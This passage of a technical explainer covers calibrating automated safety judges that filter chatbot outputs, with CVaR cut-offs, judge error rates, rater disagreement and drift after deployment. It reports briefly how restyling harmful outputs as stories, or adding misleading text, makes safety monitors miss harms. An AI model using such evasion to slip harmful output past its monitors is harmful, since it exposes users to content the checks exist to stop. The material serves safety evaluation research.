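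If one of those seven is a story and the judge gives it 0.08 instead of 0.70, the third-lowest score becomes 0.10 and the cut-off drops from 0.40 to 0.10. If 300 harmless answers have scores in between, the system now refuses all of them because of one missed harm. A false alarm has a much smaller effect, since a harmless answer with a score of 0.9 adds one refusal and leaves the cut-off where it was.

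The guarantee holds despite both mistakes because people's ratings determine the losses. A developer who skips calibration and blocks whatever the judge flags has no such guarantee, and every harm the judge misses reaches a user.

### The same content as a story

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured the two error rates separately for four safety judges, using 100 model outputs. A majority of three annotators had labeled half of the outputs harmful. Another language model rewrote the outputs as bullet points, news reports or stories. New human labels for the rewritten versions matched the old ones at least 99% of the time.

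| Judge | Missed harms: original | Missed harms: story | False alarms: original | False alarms: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each percentage is out of 50 outputs, so two points is one output. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more harms in story form, which is hard to attribute to chance, but LLaMA Guard's extra false alarms amount to only three outputs. News style doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses to 24%, and bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges. Text that an attacker adds to an output to mislead the judge can cause far more errors. Eiras and colleagues found cases where such text made a judge miss every harmful output.

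If 1% of a chatbot's outputs are harmful and the system blocks whatever the judge flags, CVaR at 0.99 equals the share of harms the judge misses, because the worst hundredth of outputs is exactly the harmful ones. With WildGuard, switching from the original style to stories would raise CVaR from 0.02 to 0.12. The share of outputs the system refuses would fall from about 13% to 7%, so a developer who tracked only refusals would think the filter had improved. (The refusal figures are probably too high for ordinary traffic, since the test outputs come largely from collections of harmful requests.)

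### Languages and types of harm

Government institutes have compared automated judges with people in several languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a joint test, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, that used more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. It reports that judges differed most from human experts in Japanese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports joint tests in which the discrepancy between judges and people exceeded 5% in six of ten languages. The largest differences were on privacy in English and on attempts to get round the model's safeguards in every other language where testers included them.

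In a joint test of AI agents reported by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), automated judges disagreed with human annotators on the safety of about 23% of one model's runs and 28% of another's. These rates don't show which way the judges erred, but AISI also reports that the judges were more lenient than the annotators in most languages. Lenient errors are the more serious kind for calibration because they let unsafe runs pass as safe.

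*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, compares GPT-4o with human annotators using Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e that would arise by chance, given how often each side uses each label:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.70 for health misinformation, but 0.61 for political manipulation and for gender and caste discrimination, and 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts. Across languages, the reported values ranged from 0.63 for Kannada to 0.69 for Hindi. A single cut-off for all types of harm will therefore tend to be too strict for some and too lenient for others, even if the overall risk meets its target.

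### Near-chance accuracy on attacked models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much worse result. The study applied five attack methods to four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests, and collected 6,642 human ratings of the outputs on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Outputs rated 3 or more counted as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four safety judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45% when Llama-3.1-8B answered plain harmful requests and 58% when Gemma-27B did.

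Changing the threshold didn't help. JailJudge, one of the four judges, ranked a harmful output above a harmless one with a probability between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. On Llama's outputs, the judges' scores didn't follow the five-level human ratings in any consistent way, even when averaged across judges. For some requests, nearly all the judges agreed and were wrong.

To save labelling work, people rated only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. They found 1,437 of them harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). So nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms, and these made up all the harmless outputs in the test.

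A judge can be accurate overall and still score near chance in such a test. For example, if 200 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and a judge flags 180 of those and 588 of the harmless ones, its overall accuracy is 94%, but only 23% of its flags are correct. An exact copy of this judge, tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless flagged outputs, would call them all harmful and be right half the time. The real judges aren't copies of StrongREJECT, but they may share many of its mistakes. The near-chance figure is therefore good evidence about doubtful outputs but poor evidence about ordinary traffic. It also leaves out the harms StrongREJECT missed, which are the ones that would lower a cut-off.

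Accuracy also varied by type of harm and by request. It averaged 70% on the 41 easiest requests, but the researchers picked these by the judges' accuracy on the same data, so the figure is probably too high.

### Judges that keep their own definition of harm

A developer may want a different safety policy from the one a judge learned in training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether 13 judges follow a new definition of safety given in the prompt. One definition counted every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other counted any mention of a harm category as unsafe, even a neutral request for information.

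On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average but should have changed more than 15%. Their accuracy fell by up to 0.15. They were about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one, which suggests that they mostly relied on what they had learned in training. They changed more than twice as many verdicts when the prompt didn't mention safety and asked them to sort texts into classes "1" and "2" under the same rules.

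How serious this is depends on whether the policy becomes more lenient or stricter. If a more lenient policy leaves the judge too strict, it raises false alarms. If a stricter policy makes 15% of outputs newly harmful and the judge catches a third of those, the other 10% of outputs have low machine scores even though human raters consider them harmful. CVaR at 0.9 then stays close to 1 until the cut-off drops below those scores, and by then few harmless answers may be left.

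Automated judges do better when given facts they lack. When Alloula and colleagues gave the judges explanations of slang and events from after July 2024, their average F1 score (a combined measure of missed harms and false alarms) rose by 0.06.

### Raters who disagree with each other

All of these error rates treat the human label as correct, but people also disagree. In a check of the labels in *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten annotators rated each item. They were given the relevant safety rule and only had to decide whether the item broke it, but individual answers matched the benchmark's label only 81.6% of the time.

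Very different patterns can produce this average. About eight in ten annotators might side with the label on every item, or they might all agree on 63% of the items and split evenly on the other 37%. In the second case, the ratings of the split items mostly reflect who happened to be on the panel.

Averaging the ratings hides disagreement among raters, and the effect is largest in the tail. Suppose each of ten raters considers a different 1% of answers seriously harmful (a rating of 1) and all other answers harmless (a rating of 0). Each rater's CVaR at level 0.99 is then 1. The average rating, however, is 0.1 on 10% of answers and 0 elsewhere, so its CVaR is only 0.1. The CVaR of the average rating can never exceed the average of the raters' own CVaRs, because CVaR is subadditive and scales with the ratings.

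If raters disagree along group lines, the guarantee mainly protects the larger group. Alloula and colleagues give the example of a request about alcohol, which is unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries and ordinary elsewhere. Suppose nine in ten raters come from one group, and 1% of answers are rated 1 by the smaller group and 0 by the larger. The smaller group's ratings alone give a CVaR at 0.99 of 1, but averaging all the ratings gives 0.1, well within a target of 0.25, and taking a majority vote gives 0.

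A developer can protect both groups in two ways. The first is to calibrate separately on each group's ratings and use the stricter cut-off. Because risk rises with the cut-off, each group's CVaR then stays within the target, and splitting δ between the groups makes the guarantee hold for both at once. The second, stricter way is to set the loss for each answer to the higher of the two groups' average ratings. If each group objects to a different 0.5% of answers, each group's CVaR at level 0.99 is 0.5, but the CVaR of the higher-of-two loss is 1. Both methods need enough raters from each group, and the second is also more sensitive to careless ratings.

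Recruitment narrows the panel further. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, outside labellers first had to pass a quiz of ten examples that the researchers had labelled. Such a quiz removes careful raters who disagree with the researchers as well as careless ones. High agreement among the remaining raters then partly results from this selection, and the guarantee protects people who see harm roughly as the researchers do.

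Raters' criteria may also change as they work. Suppose they give a borderline insult 0.2 at the start of the week and would give the same insult 0.5 by the end. If they rate the answers in random order, the calibration set mixes the two standards, and borderline insults average about 0.35. Working upwards from the lowest machine score saves labour but gives a worse result. Raters then score the low-scoring answers, which decide whether a strict cut-off passes, early in the week while they are still lenient, so the cut-off comes out too high by their final standard. Shuffling the answers avoids this but requires some extra ratings. Re-rating a sample of early answers at the end shows whether the standard has changed.

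### Trust or Escalate

People disagree more on some cases than on others, and a judge that could recognise the difficult ones could leave them to people. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give such a judge a guarantee. Their judge compares two answers and predicts which one people prefer. It also reports a confidence c(x), and the system accepts the verdict only if the confidence is at least a threshold τ. (The paper writes λ for this threshold.) If people and judge may disagree on at most a share η of accepted verdicts, the promise is

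$$\mathbb{P}_D\Big(\mathbb{P}\big(\text{judge}=\text{human majority}\mid c(x)\ge\hat\tau\big)\ge 1-\eta\Big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

This guarantee holds with high probability and covers only the error rate among accepted verdicts. Calibration uses a few hundred comparisons with known human preferences.

1. Start with a high threshold and count the accepted comparisons and the disagreements among them.
2. Compute the exact binomial upper bound on the disagreement rate.
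3. If the bound is at most η, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

With η = 0.15, δ = 0.1 and 300 accepted comparisons, the threshold passes if there are at most 36 disagreements, or 12%. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the first threshold has to accept at least 22 comparisons to pass, even if there are no disagreements.

At any fixed threshold, each accepted comparison has the same independent chance of disagreement, so the binomial bound is valid. The appendix then applies the bound to the chosen threshold, but that threshold was chosen using the data, so the proof needs another step. The argument for fixed sequence testing provides it, and holds even if the disagreement rate doesn't rise steadily as the threshold falls.

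The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but a poor one makes the judge abstain too often. Judges' own probabilities were overconfident, so Jung and colleagues prompt the judge several times, each time with a few examples of one annotator's choices, and average the predicted probabilities. If these "simulated annotators" disagree, confidence is low. For GPT-4 on one set of chatbot answers, this method reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095.

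To save money, the system asks a cheap model first and moves on to a stronger one only if the first abstains. Each of the three judges gets its own threshold, calibrated with a third of δ on the cases where the earlier judges abstained. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it is at most η if each judge's rate is at most η.

The next table shows results for 1,000 random splits with δ = 0.1 and 500 calibration comparisons (392 for Auto-J). Coverage is the share of comparisons on which the system gave a verdict.

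| Data | Target agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target | Runs in which GPT-4 without abstention did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 0% |
| Chatbot answers (ChatArena) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 0% |
| Chatbot answers (ChatArena) | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% | 13.9% |
| Mixed tasks (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 0% |

The success rates are very close to the required 90%, so the method is not much more cautious than it needs to be. When the researchers used GPT-4 alone on the summaries and left out the statistical margin, picking the threshold at which disagreement on the calibration data was just below 10%, they met the target in only 47.5% of runs. For the 80% target on chatbot answers, the system cost about a fifth as much as GPT-4 alone would have.

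The judge also tended to abstain when people disagreed more. For 600 chatbot comparisons with three to five annotators each, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority when the judge gave a verdict, and 82% when it abstained. This is encouraging, though the 21 annotators were all fluent in English, had a degree and had passed a qualification test.

### Search, several judges and shortlists

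Three papers from August 2026 extend this approach. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) describe a fact-checking judge that searches the web and tries again when it is uncertain, and abstains only if it is still uncertain. On one set of trivia questions, with a permitted error rate of 20%, a 14-billion-parameter judge settled about 45% of cases without searching.

Calibration searches over pairs of thresholds, one for each attempt, and selects the pair that accepts the most cases while keeping a binomial bound on the error rate within the target. The proof covers any pair fixed in advance, but the developer uses the best of many. With 1,000 calibration cases there may be a million pairs, and some will pass by luck. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a version that divides δ by the number of pairs. For a target error rate of 20% and δ = 0.05, dividing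 by a million raises the smallest number of error-free cases that can pass only from 14 to 76. In the experiments, "correct" meant matching a reference answer, by text comparison or according to another model, so the results don't measure agreement with people.

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) combine several judges in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* and test the combination on 1,800 pairs of chatbot answers with human preferences. Models spread their scores differently, so some would almost always abstain under one shared threshold. The method therefore finds a separate threshold for each judge, multiplies all the thresholds by a common factor and takes a majority vote. It uses conformal risk control to choose the factor.

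The guarantee is weaker than that of *Trust or Escalate* because it is marginal instead of high-probability, and because it averages the loss over all cases, counting each abstention as 0. Judges that abstained on 80% of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest would meet a target of 0.1, because 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The algorithm also computes the separate thresholds from the same rated pairs that later determine the common factor, so those pairs are no longer exchangeable with the next one. Cheng and colleagues claim that exchangeability survives, but ensuring this would require a separate set of ratings for the first step. With a few judges and many pairs, the difference is probably small.

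Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, consider a choice among 5, 10 or 20 answers. With more options, confidence becomes a worse guide to agreement. For one judge choosing among summaries, the share of threshold pairs in the wrong order (a higher threshold with lower agreement) rose from 14% with 5 options to 34% with 20. Their method first makes a shortlist. It records how far down the judge's ranking people's favourite was in the calibration cases, and takes enough of the top answers to include the favourite with probability at least 1 − η₁. It then picks one answer from the shortlist if its lead over the runner-up is large enough, with an error rate of at most η₂ when the favourite is there. Together these give an agreement of at least

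$$(1-\eta_1)(1-\eta_2),$$

or 81% if both rates are 10%. The product requires an extra assumption, that the shortlist doesn't lose the favourite more often in the cases the judge accepts. Li and colleagues support it with experiments. It also mixes a marginal guarantee for the shortlist with a high-probability one for the choice, and a particular calibration set could produce a shortlist that misses the favourite more often than η₁.

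### Agreeing 99% of the time

All three papers and *Trust or Escalate* bound how often judges err, but a low error rate is very weak evidence that a judge catches rare harms. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a judge that labels every output safe agrees with people 99% of the time. Suppose a developer calibrates this judge on 500 outputs, five of which are harmful. The 95% upper bound on its error rate is 2.1%, so the procedure would certify 97% agreement with no abstentions, even though every harmful output passes and CVaR at 0.99 is 1.

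A useful judge can agree with people less often than a useless one. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a judge that catches 80% of the harms and flags 1% of harmless outputs agrees with people 98.8% of the time, while a judge that flags nothing agrees 99% of the time. Kappa distinguishes the two, at about 0.57 for the first judge and 0 for the second. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports high percentage overlap between automated judges but kappa-like coefficients near zero or below.

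Abstention helps only if the judge abstains on outputs it would otherwise misjudge. Two judges might each score the same 1,000 outputs, ten of them harmful, abstaining on 100 and calling the other 900 safe. If the first abstains on eight of the harmful outputs and the second on none, their error rates on accepted verdicts are 0.2% and 1.1%, so both satisfy a limit of 2%. But if the system refuses whenever the judge abstains, CVaR at 0.99 is 0.2 with the first judge and 1 with the second.

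### From an error rate to a bound on harm

An error rate does imply a bound on CVaR if it is low enough. Suppose the system shows only outputs that the judge confidently calls safe. These make up a share s of all outputs, and at most a share η of them are harmful. For losses of 0 or 1,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta\le\frac{s\,\eta}{1-\beta}.$$

Keeping CVaR at level 0.99 below 0.25 while showing nearly everything requires η to be at most 0.0025. That means 99.75% agreement, far above the 80% to 90% in the experiments. Confirming it takes about 1,200 accepted outputs with no misses, the same minimum as for any other method. The formula also requires η to count only missed harms. If it counts false alarms too, a judge that flags 1% of harmless outputs can never pass, however safe the outputs it lets through are.

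Reducing graded ratings to yes-or-no labels loses information that more such labels can't restore. If "harmful" means a human rating of at least 0.5, every output that people label safe could still have a rating just under 0.5. The lowest CVaR that these labels can guarantee is therefore about 0.5, even if the judge never errs.

A simpler approach is to drop the error rate and use 1 minus the judge's confidence that an answer is safe as the machine score. If the loss is the worst human rating among the answers that pass, all the earlier bounds on CVaR apply. This requires human ratings of individual answers on an absolute scale, whereas *Trust or Escalate* needs only pairwise preferences. If several judges run in sequence, the developer can tie their thresholds to a common factor, as Cheng and colleagues do, and calibrate that factor for CVaR, provided the ratios between thresholds come from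 separate data.

A developer who also wants few false alarms can keep the agreement guarantee alongside the CVaR guarantee. For both to hold with 95% confidence, the developer sets δ to 0.025 for each.

Refusing the outputs on which the judge abstains adds no harm. Sending them to a human reviewer gives more users an answer, but any harm the reviewer misses counts towards the loss. With the first judge in the last example, eight harmful outputs go to review. If a single reviewer misses one in five of the harms that the full rating panel would mark, 1.6 of the eight get through, and CVaR at 0.99 rises from 0.2 to 0.36. The calibration therefore has to include the review step. Review also takes a lot of labor at scale. A chatbot with a million outputs a day and a 10% abstention rate needs 100,000 reviews daily, or more than 800 hours of work at half a minute each.

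## 2019 to 2026: When prompts, models or raters change after calibration

All the guarantees so far assume that the system and its users stay as they were when people rated the calibration set. A chatbot deployed for months will probably break this assumption, because users find new uses for it and developers replace its parts.

### Four changes

The loss at a given cut-off depends on the prompt, the model's answers, the judge's scores and the human ratings. A change in any one of these can raise the risk above α, even if the others stay the same.

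| What changes | Can the developer notice it without new human ratings? | Are the old ratings still usable? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Often, from the prompts, the machine scores or the refusal rate | Yes, with weights, if the calibration set included similar prompts |
| Model | Yes, by running the old prompts again and comparing the answers | Only for the old model's answers |
| Judge | Yes, by scoring the old answers again | Yes |
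| Human standards | No | No |

A new judge is the cheapest change to deal with, because people's ratings of the old answers are still valid. The cut-off does have to be recalibrated. If the new judge halves every score, for example, a cut-off of 0.4 lets through answers that used to score up to 0.8. The developer can score the old answers with the new judge and repeat the calibration without paying for new ratings, provided the new judge has not learned from the calibration ratings. However, if the developer saved money by having people rate answers in order of machine score and stop early, some of the unrated answers may score low with the new judge, and people then have to rate them.

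A new model needs new human ratings because it writes different answers. Comparing the automated scores of old and new answers is a useful first check, but the new model may produce a kind of harm that the scorer misses.

A change in human standards does not show up in the prompts, answers or machine scores. Chen and colleagues mention shifting human opinions as one possible reason why judges and people disagree. Re-rating a sample of old answers reveals such a shift, as it does during calibration. If no rating rises by more than 0.05, CVaR rises by at most 0.05. But if a stricter policy raises the losses of 1% of prompts from 0 to 1, CVaR at 0.99 can rise from 0 to 1.

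If new prompts make up a share d of the traffic and the rest stays the same, the mean loss rises by at most d, because no loss exceeds 1. CVaR at level β can rise by as much as d/(1 − β). With 1% new prompts, the mean can rise by up to 0.01, CVaR at 0.9 by up to 0.1, and CVaR at 0.99 by up to 1, the full range of the loss.

Detecting a change doesn't show whether it is harmful. With a million prompts a day, a rise in the refusal rate from 5% to 5.1% is more than four standard errors, but it may have nothing to do with harm. But a new slang term that the judge scores as harmless could make one prompt in a thousand harmful while barely affecting the machine scores. CVaR at 0.999 would then be 1.

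### Weighting the old ratings

When only the mix of prompts changes, which statisticians call *covariate shift*, the old ratings can still support a guarantee if the developer knows how the mix changed. In 2019, Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas worked out how to correct conformal prediction for this shift. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) applies their correction to prediction intervals.

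Each rated prompt gets a weight w(x), its probability in the new traffic divided by its probability in the old. According to *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026), conformal risk control keeps its marginal guarantee if the developer uses the weighted average of the losses. The imaginary worst-case prompt gets the weight of the next prompt, x, so the condition for a cut-off becomes

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,L_i(\lambda)+w(x)\,B}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)+w(x)}\le\alpha.$$

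Suppose medical questions made up 1% of the traffic during calibration and now make up 10%. Each medical prompt then has a weight of 10, and any other prompt has a weight of 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. If 20% of medical prompts and 0.1% of the others have a loss of 1, the harm rate rises from 0.3% to 2.1%, and CVaR at 0.9 rises from 0.03 to 0.21. Among 1,000 prompts rated for calibration, ten are medical, and typically two of those have a loss of 1. The unweighted ratings would still give a CVaR of about 0.03, while the weighted ratings give about 0.21.

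The correction is right on average, but it depends almost entirely on ten prompts. There is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of the ten is harmful, in which case the weighted estimate of CVaR is only about 0.01. A common formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 550 here, but it ignores the losses. The 95% normal margin for CVaR is 0.23 with the weighted ratings and would be 0.07 with 1,000 ratings from the new traffic, so the 1,000 old ratings estimate CVaR about as precisely as 100 new ones would.

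Large weights make estimates least reliable in the tail, which contains few prompts even before weighting. At β = 0.99, the tail holds a hundredth of the total weight, or about 10 out of 1,000. A single medical prompt with a weight of 10 can therefore make up the whole tail, and the estimated CVaR can be one person's rating of one answer.

The same problem affects finite-sample guarantees. A developer can combine weighting with the transformed loss of Yeh and colleagues. With β = 0.99, a threshold of 0 and no harm in any of the 1,000 rated prompts, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.09 if the next prompt is ordinary and 0.99 if it is medical. If the target is 0.25, the system could answer ordinary prompts but would have to refuse every medical prompt. It would need 3,990 harm-free rated prompts to answer medical ones, instead of 399 if the traffic had not changed.

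High-probability bounds need a limit on the weights. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* assumes such a limit and warns that capping large weights reduces variability but generally biases the estimate. When the largest weight is 10, Hoeffding's margin for the mean over 1,000 prompts grows tenfold, from 0.039 to 0.39. Capping the medical weight at 5 would halve the margin, but it would also lower the average estimate of CVaR at 0.9 from 0.21 to 0.11.

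Developers rarely know the weights exactly. They can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, but *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* describes the guarantee for estimated weights as an open problem. Weighting cannot correct for prompts of a kind that could not have appeared in the calibration set. It also cannot correct for a new model or a change in the raters' standards, because it assumes that the same prompt still leads to the same distribution of ratings.

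Chen and colleagues only suggested in 2025 that weighting might work for L-statistics. The estimate is easy to adapt. One sorts the losses, gives each its share of the total weight instead of 1/n, and averages the worst 1 − β. The variance formula and the proof would also have to change. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses weights for systems that withhold some outputs, but it targets an expected loss. *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (2026) is closer because it calibrates a tail measure, VaR, with weights that depend on the current state of the market. However, it controls a single quantile rather than CVaR.

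### The smallest share a system must withhold

After a large change, there may no longer be a useful cut-off. Kotte (2026) studies this in a single-author preprint, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, for tasks with checkable answers, such as extracting names from text, filling in JSON records and answering factual questions. A filter shows an output only if its confidence score is high enough, and the target α applies to the average loss among the outputs shown.

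Let μ be the average loss before filtering and a the share of outputs the system withholds. The outputs it shows have an average loss of at most α, and the withheld ones have an average loss of at most 1. Therefore

$$\mu\le(1-a)\,\alpha+a,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

A 3-billion-parameter model had an average loss of 0.42 when extracting names from news articles. To meet a target of 0.10, any valid filter must withhold at least 35.6% of its outputs. For a 72-billion-parameter model with an average loss of 0.24, the minimum is 15.6%. If all losses are 0 or 1 and the score ranks outputs perfectly, a filter can reach this minimum by withholding only wrong outputs. In practice, scores rank outputs imperfectly, so filters must withhold more, and even a tighter statistical bound can't bring the share below the minimum.

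The formula also applies to harm ratings, except that a refusal counts as a loss of 0 and the target covers all prompts. When losses are 0 or 1, a CVaR target allows harm on a share α(1 − β) of prompts. If the system has one answer per prompt and a share μ of those answers is harmful, it must refuse at least μ − α(1 − β) of prompts. With β = 0.99 and α = 0.25, this minimum is 0.75% of prompts when 1% of answers are harmful, and 4.75% if new users raise the harm rate to 5%. A system with several candidate answers may need fewer refusals because it can show a different one. For rare harms the minimum is low, and most refusals come from the judge's mistakes.

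### Fourteen failures in sixteen transfers

Kotte also moved fixed thresholds from one dataset to another without recalibrating them. Twelve runs moved thresholds from news articles to social media or Wikipedia, and four moved them from trivia questions to questions people had typed into Google. The target was an average loss of 0.10 among the outputs shown. The thresholds missed it in 14 of the 16 runs, and in the other two the filter withheld nearly everything.

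In some runs, the filter no longer reduced the average loss by much. For the 3-billion-parameter model on social media, the average loss was 0.52 for outputs that passed the filter and 0.53 for all outputs.

These failures are weaker evidence about distribution shift than they look. The average loss on the new datasets was between 0.40 and 0.84, so the target could not be met without withholding a large share of outputs. It was hard to meet even before the change of dataset. Kotte's comparison of model sizes lists no certified threshold at 0.10 on the news or trivia data, and the same thresholds might have failed without any change. A chatbot that is harmful on one prompt in a thousand has a much lower average loss, so the failure rate of 14 in 16 does not indicate how often its cut-off would fail.

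Kotte then tried a threshold that adapts after each output, and it also failed in 14 of 16 runs at each of seven step sizes. The preprint's update rule seems to have the wrong sign. The filter shows outputs with confidence above the threshold, but the rule lowers the threshold after a bad output, which lets more outputs through. Consistent with this, the adaptive filter withheld at most 10% of outputs in eight runs, although those it showed had average losses of 0.43 to 0.73. A rule that tightened after bad outputs would have withheld far more, so the experiment is weak evidence about adaptive methods in general.

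A third filter, which shows nothing until it has certified a threshold from the labels so far, had no violations in the 16 runs. It needs labels for withheld outputs as well as shown ones. With labels on withheld outputs, people can learn that a looser threshold has become safe without testing it on users. Kotte argues that labels on shown outputs alone can never be enough under arbitrary change, because an adversary can make the first shown output a bad one. But the same adversary would succeed even if people labelled every output, since nobody can label an output before it exists.

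### Adjusting the cut-off after every rating

Weighting requires knowing in advance how the prompts have changed. *Online* methods instead keep collecting ratings and adjust the cut-off in response. *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* notes that online methods have long-run guarantees under arbitrary change but react only after something has gone wrong.

Chen and colleagues extended this approach to CVaR in a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In round t, the developer uses the cut-off λₜ and then learns the loss Lₜ, the worst human rating among the answers that passed. They assume nothing else about the data, and an adversary may choose the prompts after seeing λₜ.

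The method uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's transformed loss, as Yeh and colleagues do, but the threshold changes from round to round. In round t, the threshold is cₜ and the transformed loss is ℓₜ.

The first update moves the cut-off:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t-\gamma\,(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

It becomes stricter when the transformed loss is above the target and looser when it is below. The step size γ controls how fast.

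The second update chooses the next threshold:

$$c_{t+1}=\arg\min_{0\le c\le1}\Big\{\sqrt{q_t}\,\big(c-\tfrac12\big)^2+\sum_{s=1}^{t}\Big[c+\frac{\max(L_s-c,\,0)}{1-\beta}\Big]\Big\}.$$

The sum is smallest at the threshold that would have been best over all rounds so far. The first term pulls c towards the middle of the scale, which limits how much c changes in early rounds. The value of qₜ grows after every round, and it grows more if the loss was above c. Its square root grows more slowly than the sum, so the first term has less effect on c over time.

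For example, suppose each loss is 0 or 1, β = 0.9, α = 0.1, γ = 0.05, and c has settled at 0. The cut-off rises by 0.005 after a harmless round. After a harmful round, the transformed loss is 10 and the cut-off falls by 0.495. These changes balance when there are 99 harmless rounds for each harmful one, which is a harm rate of 1% and a CVaR of exactly 0.1.

The refusals come in bursts. If the cut-off is 0.6 and there are two harmful rounds in a row, the cut-off drops to −0.39. The system then refuses everything for about 80 rounds, until the cut-off is above 0 again. Even with a useless judge, the method can meet its target by refusing everything for long enough.

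### 100,000 rounds

The guarantee concerns the CVaR of the losses that actually occurred, L₁ to L_T. The proof has two parts. The average transformed loss exceeds α by at most

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left(\frac34+\frac{1}{4(1-\beta)}\right)\frac{\sqrt{T+1}}{T}$$

plus a term that shrinks with 1/T. (This form holds for β of at least 0.5.) The realised CVaR can in turn be above the average transformed loss, but only by a quarter of β/(1 − β), times the same factor √(T + 1)/T.

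At β = 0.9, β/(1 − β) is 9, so the first constant is 9 × 3.25 = 29.25. The second is 2.25. The leading terms therefore add up to about 31.5/√T, which falls to 0.1 only after about 100,000 rounds. With a target of 0.1, the developer would then know that the realised CVaR was at most about 0.2.

| Tail level β | Leading terms | Rounds until they fall to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6/√T | 3,600 |
| 0.85 | 15.1/√T | 23,000 |
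| 0.9 | 31.5/√T | 99,000 |
| 0.99 | 2,574/√T | 660 million |

The constant for β = 0.9 is larger than necessary. The proof bounds the realised CVaR in an intermediate step, then converts this to a bound on the average transformed loss and back to one on CVaR. Using the intermediate bound directly gives 22.5/√T, which falls to 0.1 after about 51,000 rounds. At β = 0.99, this reduces the number of rounds needed by less than a tenth.

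For a mean loss, the excess of similar methods shrinks much faster, as 1/T. Chen and colleagues attribute the slower rate to the difficulty of learning the threshold c from rare events. They prove that at β = 0.9 an adversary can make the total loss from any method's choices of c exceed that of the best fixed c by about 1.2√T. For their own method, this gap is at most about 6.75√T.

These are worst-case figures, and on ordinary data the realised CVaR should approach the target much sooner. But in each round, people must rate the answers that pass the current cut-off. They don't have to rate blocked answers, because the updates use only the loss at that cut-off. With one passing answer per round and half a minute per rating, 100,000 rounds take more than 800 hours. The operator of a chatbot that receives a million prompts a day could have people rate answers to a random thousand of them each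 day and reach 100,000 rounds in 100 days. The bound would then cover only those prompts, and extending it to the others would require another statistical margin. Replacing the raters with a judge would avoid this work, but the method would then control the judge's scores instead of human ratings.

The online method's guarantee also doesn't cover the next output. A realised CVaR of 0.1 at β = 0.9 over 100,000 rounds allows a loss of 1 on any 1,000 of those rounds. An attacker who waits for a long harmless stretch will meet a looser cut-off than one who arrives just after an incident. Calibration methods for a stable population do cover future prompts as a group. The online method gives up that coverage so that it needs no assumption about how prompts, models, judges or raters change.

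### Toxicity that drifts

Chen and colleagues tested the method on toxic text from Llama 3.2-3B. As in 2025, Detoxify replaced human raters, and a retrained copy of it supplied the machine scores. The target was 0.1, the step size was 0.05, and the tail levels ranged from 0.75 to 0.9.

To simulate change, the researchers sorted the candidate answers to each prompt by machine score and picked one at a random rank. A parameter, a, controlled how often the pick came from the top. At a = 1 every rank was equally likely, and at a = 5 the chance of picking from the top tenth was 41%. One setting kept a at 1, another raised it gradually, and a third added sudden jumps between 0.5 and 5.

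In all three settings the realised CVaR settled near the target, with larger fluctuations when the data changed. The cut-off stayed fairly steady in the first setting and fell over time in the other two. The paper plots these results without the first 100 rounds, when the method was still adjusting, but in real use those rounds would affect users too. The results are much better than the theory guarantees. At β = 0.85, the theory guarantees only a CVaR below about 0.26, even after 10,000 rounds.

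The comparison with a fixed cut-off from the L-statistic method is less informative, because that cut-off was so strict that CVaR stayed well below the target even as the answers became more toxic. The experiment therefore contains no case in which the drift made a fixed cut-off unsafe.

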